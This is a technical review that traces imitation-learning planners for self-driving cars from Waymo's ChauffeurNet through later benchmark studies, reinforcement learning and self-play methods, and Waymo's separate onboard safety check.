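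The 2018 paper says that the car reproduced the behavior seen in simulation and drove "for long durations" without leaving its path. It doesn't give the distance, the speed or how often a safety driver took over, whereas NVIDIA's team had reported the share of time that its car steered itself. The paper's introduction mentions other road users and traffic lights in the same sentence as the real car, but the descriptions of the track drive mention only lanes, stop signs and turns. The drive therefore shows that the whole system could run on a car, but provides little evidence of how reliably it did so.

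### What the network could not do

Some of the failures Bansal and colleagues reported occurred because the network's input drawings didn't reach far enough. The network had trouble with merges at T-junctions and with turns from fast roads. A vehicle approaching from the side at 20 meters per second crosses the visible 40 meters in two seconds. A larger drawing would help, but it would require more computation or coarser pixels.

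ChauffeurNet couldn't handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, which the authors attributed to a lack of training examples. It sometimes got stuck while edging past an obstacle at low speed, or planned a turn the car couldn't make, for instance because the turning radius was too large. In rare situations it could be too aggressive, such as by trying to pass a slow vehicle.

The authors mentioned one possible safeguard. Because the network assigns a probability to every pixel, software could rule out some positions before choosing a waypoint, such as those that would require speeding or lie too far from a reference path. They didn't report any tests of this.

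The authors judged the network "not yet fully competitive" with conventional motion planning, in which software calculates a path explicitly, but gave no figures for the comparison. They thought the most important improvement would be to explore rare and difficult situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. They said merging might need this because the right action depends on how other drivers react. They hadn't attempted such exploration because it requires realistic simulations of other people's behavior.

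In its blog post, Waymo gave a more general reason why adding demonstrations would not be enough. Deep learning finds correlations, and Waymo argued that it probably can't work out causes from recordings alone, without simulating what would happen if something were different. Removing the stop sign is a simple test of this kind. Knowing why an expert braked also helps engineers see what to fix when the network fails to brake, which Waymo considered especially important where safety is at stake. The company wanted to be able to make such fixes one at a time so that a system could keep improving.

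The argument that imitating recorded driving is not enough is plausible, but the experiments don't settle how much additional data could have improved the results. The team changed the losses and added perturbations but didn't report how the results varied with the amount of recorded driving, so the finding applies only to the 60 days of driving it used.

Waymo did not present ChauffeurNet as a replacement for the software in its cars. Its planner at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning to compare many possible actions. Waymo had refined that planner over 10 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation, and called the bar for a fully learned replacement "incredibly high". It saw more immediate uses for parts of such a network, either in the existing planner or as simulated road users that react to the car being tested.

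## 2019 to 2026: from synthesized perturbations to training in simulation

ChauffeurNet's tests left open how much past motion dropout helped. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of past motion directly. They used nuPlan, a public benchmark based on 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. A planner drives in closed loop for 15 seconds per scenario and gets a score from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules. In non-reactive mode, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive mode, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's speed according to the gap ahead.

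### Hiding the past and displacing the car

On 280 randomly chosen scenarios with log replay, a network given the car's past motion scored 61, while one given only the car's current position and heading scored 86. In open loop, the network given past motion scored higher, 90 to 81. Similarly, M0 had made smaller prediction errors than M4 but had driven worse.

Even the current speed can serve as a shortcut, since a car's speed usually changes little from one moment to the next. Adding speed to the network's inputs of position and heading lowered the closed-loop score from 86 to 81. Cheng and colleagues then gave a network the speed, acceleration and steering angle but hid each of them at random during training, a method similar to past motion dropout. This raised the score from 83.2 to 86.5 on the random scenarios, and from 67.6 to 72.7 on scenarios chosen because a good rule-based planner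 had done badly in them. The network did at least as well as the one given only position and heading, and it could still use the car's speed.

In the same study, perturbing the training examples by displacing the car raised the position-and-heading network's score only from 71.9 to 74.3. When the software also shifted all coordinates to put the displaced car back at the origin, the score rose to 86.0. Without that shift, the network trains on examples where its car is away from the origin, which never happens when it drives. ChauffeurNet always drew the car at the same pixel, so its design already included this step.

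For a network that received past motion, perturbations made almost no difference (65.8 without them and 65.1 with them). Cheng and colleagues suspected that the network's main problem was copying past motion, and that learning to recover from a displacement did nothing to fix this. The two techniques may depend on each other in ChauffeurNet too.

A result from Cheng and colleagues goes against ChauffeurNet's use of a fitted curve as the return path. Their model scored 86.0 when the target for each displaced car was the expert's recorded path, but 81.4 when it was a computed smooth return path. They suggested that computed paths don't resemble expert driving closely enough, and that the controller can correct small deviations by itself. Their network and controller differ from Waymo's, so ChauffeurNet might not have gained from keeping the recorded path.

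*Imitation with Spatial-Temporal Heatmap* (2023), which describes the runner-up in that year's nuPlan competition, credits ChauffeurNet for the idea of synthesized perturbations. It displaces the car by up to a meter along each axis, twice ChauffeurNet's limit. In *PLUTO*, Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024) call the technique standard practice.

Their planner, PLUTO, also has penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. For the off-road penalty, software covers the car with three circles at each point of the planned path and looks up the distance from each circle's center to the nearest off-road area. The penalty applies if that distance is less than the circle's radius plus a safety margin. It is calculated from the path the car will follow, whereas ChauffeurNet's was calculated from a separate map of the car's body.

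Randomly hiding inputs such as the car's speed raised PLUTO's score from 87.0 to 89.6, and adding the penalties raised it only to 90.0. But ordinary recorded driving leaves little room for improvement in safety. PLUTO already scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions without the penalties, and 98.0 with them. ChauffeurNet's parked-car test, by contrast, consisted entirely of situations in which a collision was likely.

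Bansal and colleagues had removed stop signs from scenes as a test, and PLUTO used similar edits for training. Software deleted the vehicles ahead or switched a traffic light from red to green, and the network learned to represent the edited scene differently from the original. When the software deleted only vehicles that did not affect the car's path, the network learned to represent the two scenes similarly. This training raised the score from 90.7 to 91.7.

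With a rule-based check of its candidate paths, PLUTO scored 93.2 on a larger set of scenarios, compared with 93.1 for the best rule-based planner. The rule-based planner was still ahead in reactive traffic, 93.2 to 92.1. A planner based on imitation, with help from rules, had roughly caught up with conventional planning on this benchmark more than five years after Bansal and colleagues judged their network not yet competitive with it.

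The copying problem persists in networks that drive from camera images instead of a drawn top-down map. In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI published *Learning to Drive in a Day*, an open training recipe for such a network. It lists the car's own speed as one of the two inputs most likely to make a network learn shortcuts. If a policy extrapolates from the car's current speed, it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The group therefore trains the network to interpret images first and supplies the speed only in a second stage.

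The other input the network could rely on too heavily is a set of three points ahead on the intended route, because steering toward a point is easier than working out where the road goes. KE:SAI adds these points in a third stage and hides each one 91 percent of the time, so about 75 percent of the examples (0.91³) have none. The resulting network matches the best published imitation-only policies on six benchmarks after less than a day of training on eight GPUs.

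### Rewards for the same two harms

Researchers from Waymo, Google and Berkeley tested the 2018 forecast that reinforcement learning might be needed for rare situations. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) combined behavior cloning with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a method called BC-SAC.

Its rewards cover the same two harms as ChauffeurNet's main penalties. Let d be the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and e the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road:

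collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

A car 40 cm from a parked vehicle gets a collision reward of −0.6, and a car 30 cm inside the road edge gets an off-road reward of −0.7. ChauffeurNet's penalties, by contrast, apply only when the car's predicted body overlaps something.

The larger difference is where the policy gets its feedback. ChauffeurNet's penalties apply to two seconds of planned positions, starting from the car's recorded position or an artificially displaced one. BC-SAC's policy drives through ten-second scenarios in a simulator and receives rewards in the situations its own actions lead to. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total future reward of each action, so the policy can learn to avoid actions that look harmless now but lead to a collision later.

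Training maximizes the expected reward plus a weighted term for the probability the policy assigns to the expert's actions. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but only the reward guides it in situations the expert never encountered. In those situations, the reward serves the same purpose as ChauffeurNet's synthesized perturbations.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. To find difficult scenarios, the team trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the scenario in simulation. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10 percent of scenarios. A failure is a run with at least one collision or departure from the road, and route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

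| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Route progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator during training but rewards it only for resembling the expert. BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than closed-loop imitation on the hardest scenarios. On the full test set, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, but the difference is within the variation between training runs.

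BC-SAC also covered only 88 percent of the human driver's distance, because neither reward encourages it to keep moving. Adding a small reward for progress made it drive considerably farther with little loss of safety. Reinforcement learning alone did worse still, accelerating abruptly and swerving. The forecast therefore held in the difficult cases, but only for reinforcement learning combined with imitation.

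The simulator used log replay, which probably made BC-SAC look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, the car deviated from the recorded drive and a replayed vehicle then hit it. Log replay also can't teach a policy to merge, which Bansal and colleagues had thought might require reinforcement learning.

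### Driving without demonstrations

In self-play, copies of the policy control the other road users, so they all react to one another. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way at Apple without human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single network with six million parameters controlled all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

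Each road user got rewards for reaching a goal and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and running red lights. The software randomly varied the weights of these terms, so some drivers were cautious, others tended to run lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No driver could observe another's weights or goal, so the policy had to learn to cope with others whose intentions it didn't know.

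Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, compared with ChauffeurNet's 60 days. It took less than ten days on one computer with eight GPUs. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the whole run cost less than $8,000.

The policies learned to merge late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. Cars driven by early policies left their lanes and crashed. With somewhat later policies, cars got through only if they started on the right. After about 90 million km of training, all the cars merged reliably. Recordings of human driving would not have contained enough failed merges to learn from in this way.

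The finished policy beat the best previous results on three benchmarks it had never trained on, including nuPlan and a set of Waymo recordings. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 on the Waymo recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each collision and judged that only five, all on the Waymo recordings, were avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated vehicle drove into the car or because the scenario began with two objects overlapping. These are the developers' own judgments, though they published videos of the collisions.

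They also reported more than 3 million km between incidents in long simulated drives. Every other road user in those drives was a copy of the same policy, set to drive safely, so the result is weak evidence of how safely the policy would drive among human road users.

*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, extends the approach to a network that receives only camera images. Its training has two main steps:

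1. A small teacher network learns by reinforcement learning from a map and the positions of other road users. Recorded drives supply the starting scenes and the goals, but the teacher never gets a human path to copy.
2. A camera-based student network learns to reproduce the paths that the teacher drives.

The second step thus uses imitation again, with a network as the expert. The network can demonstrate any scene as often as needed and with different goals, such as turning left and turning right at the same junction, while a recording contains only the turn the driver made.

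*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a similar transfer using DAgger, with the teacher network as the expert. DAgger is neither dangerous nor tedious in simulation. The researchers chose it because reinforcement learning directly from images required too much computation.

DriveZero's teacher averaged 93.0 on nuPlan, and 93.6 when it briefly simulated several alternative actions before choosing one. Its student scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark, where the human drivers scored 94.8. The report presents both results as better than human driving, but recorded human driving is a weak baseline. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the recorded human car can't respond when other vehicles behave differently than they did in the recording. Cheng and colleagues also found that nuPlan's standard controller follows the human path imperfectly, which alone lowered the human score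 from 91.6 to 86.0 on their hard scenarios with log replay.

Self-play is no longer confined to large companies. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report that their open-source version needs one GPU instead of eight and matches both GIGAFLOW and DriveZero on benchmarks. It, too, trains entirely on synthetic maps. But in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a team that hopes to deploy a policy in the Estonian city of Tartu tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW with an earlier open simulator and fell short of its performance.

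### What simulated traffic leaves out

GIGAFLOW's policy received the positions of nearby road users from the simulator, with some noise added, so it never had to find a pedestrian in a camera image. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wrote that such policies would have to be transferred to the physical world before anyone could make claims about them there. *TerraZero* (2026) also criticizes GIGAFLOW for using synthetic maps and giving all its vehicles the same dynamics.

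A harder problem is that policies trained together can develop habits that people don't share. Two copies might settle on a rule for who goes first through a narrow gap, but the rule would fail when one of them met a human driver who expected something different. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behavior one of the main challenges for using self-play on real roads. It uses a model trained on human driving to reward the policy for acting as people would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human data to self-play for the same purpose. Recorded driving is still useful in this approach, mainly as evidence of what other people expect.

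Driver-assistance software company comma.ai reported in its release notes for *openpilot 0.11* that policies also learn to exploit artifacts of hand-coded simulators. Engineers can write more rules to remove the artifacts or restrict what the policy can represent. The company prefers neural-network simulators because more data and computation can make them more realistic.

### Waymo's separate check and the case for a single network

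By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes their software. Waymo has replaced many specialized modules with a few large learned models because it believes data should determine what is relevant, instead of "brittle human priors". A separate onboard system checks every path these models propose against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

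Bansal and colleagues had only suggested a simpler safeguard in 2018, but Waymo now calls its check "non-negotiable". The check uses AI, including reinforcement learning, so it can make mistakes, and it might miss the same dangers as the models it checks if both learned from similar data. Waymo's description doesn't include how often the check rejects a path or is wrong.

Waymo also trains and tests its software in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. It calls the replay of recorded traffic "open-loop" simulation and considers it insufficient. By this definition, which is stricter than the ChauffeurNet paper's, both ChauffeurNet's and BC-SAC's drives through recorded traffic were open-loop tests.

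Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, mainly because engineers can't easily find out how such a network reached a decision. Other developers accept that drawback. A single network has access to everything the cameras record, not just to what a separate perception system has detected. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, comma.ai proposes training an end-to-end policy on states it reaches itself, in simulators built from real driving data. The company has shipped the result in its product. But the software assists a human driver who must stay ready to take over, so its use on the road doesn't show that an end-to-end network can do without an independent check.

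PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, combines the two approaches. Its planner learns partly through self-play and proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. Waymo, comma.ai and PlusAI are each describing their own product, and none of them reports an experiment comparing the same system with and without a separate check.

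PLUTO includes a small public comparison of this kind. Its rule-based check simulates the 20 most promising paths and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. Adding the check raised the overall score from 91.7 to 93.6 and the score for avoiding collisions from 97.6 to 98.4. Comfort fell from 96.4 to 93.2 because the check triggered more emergency stops. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that selecting among paths can't help when the network proposes only bad ones.
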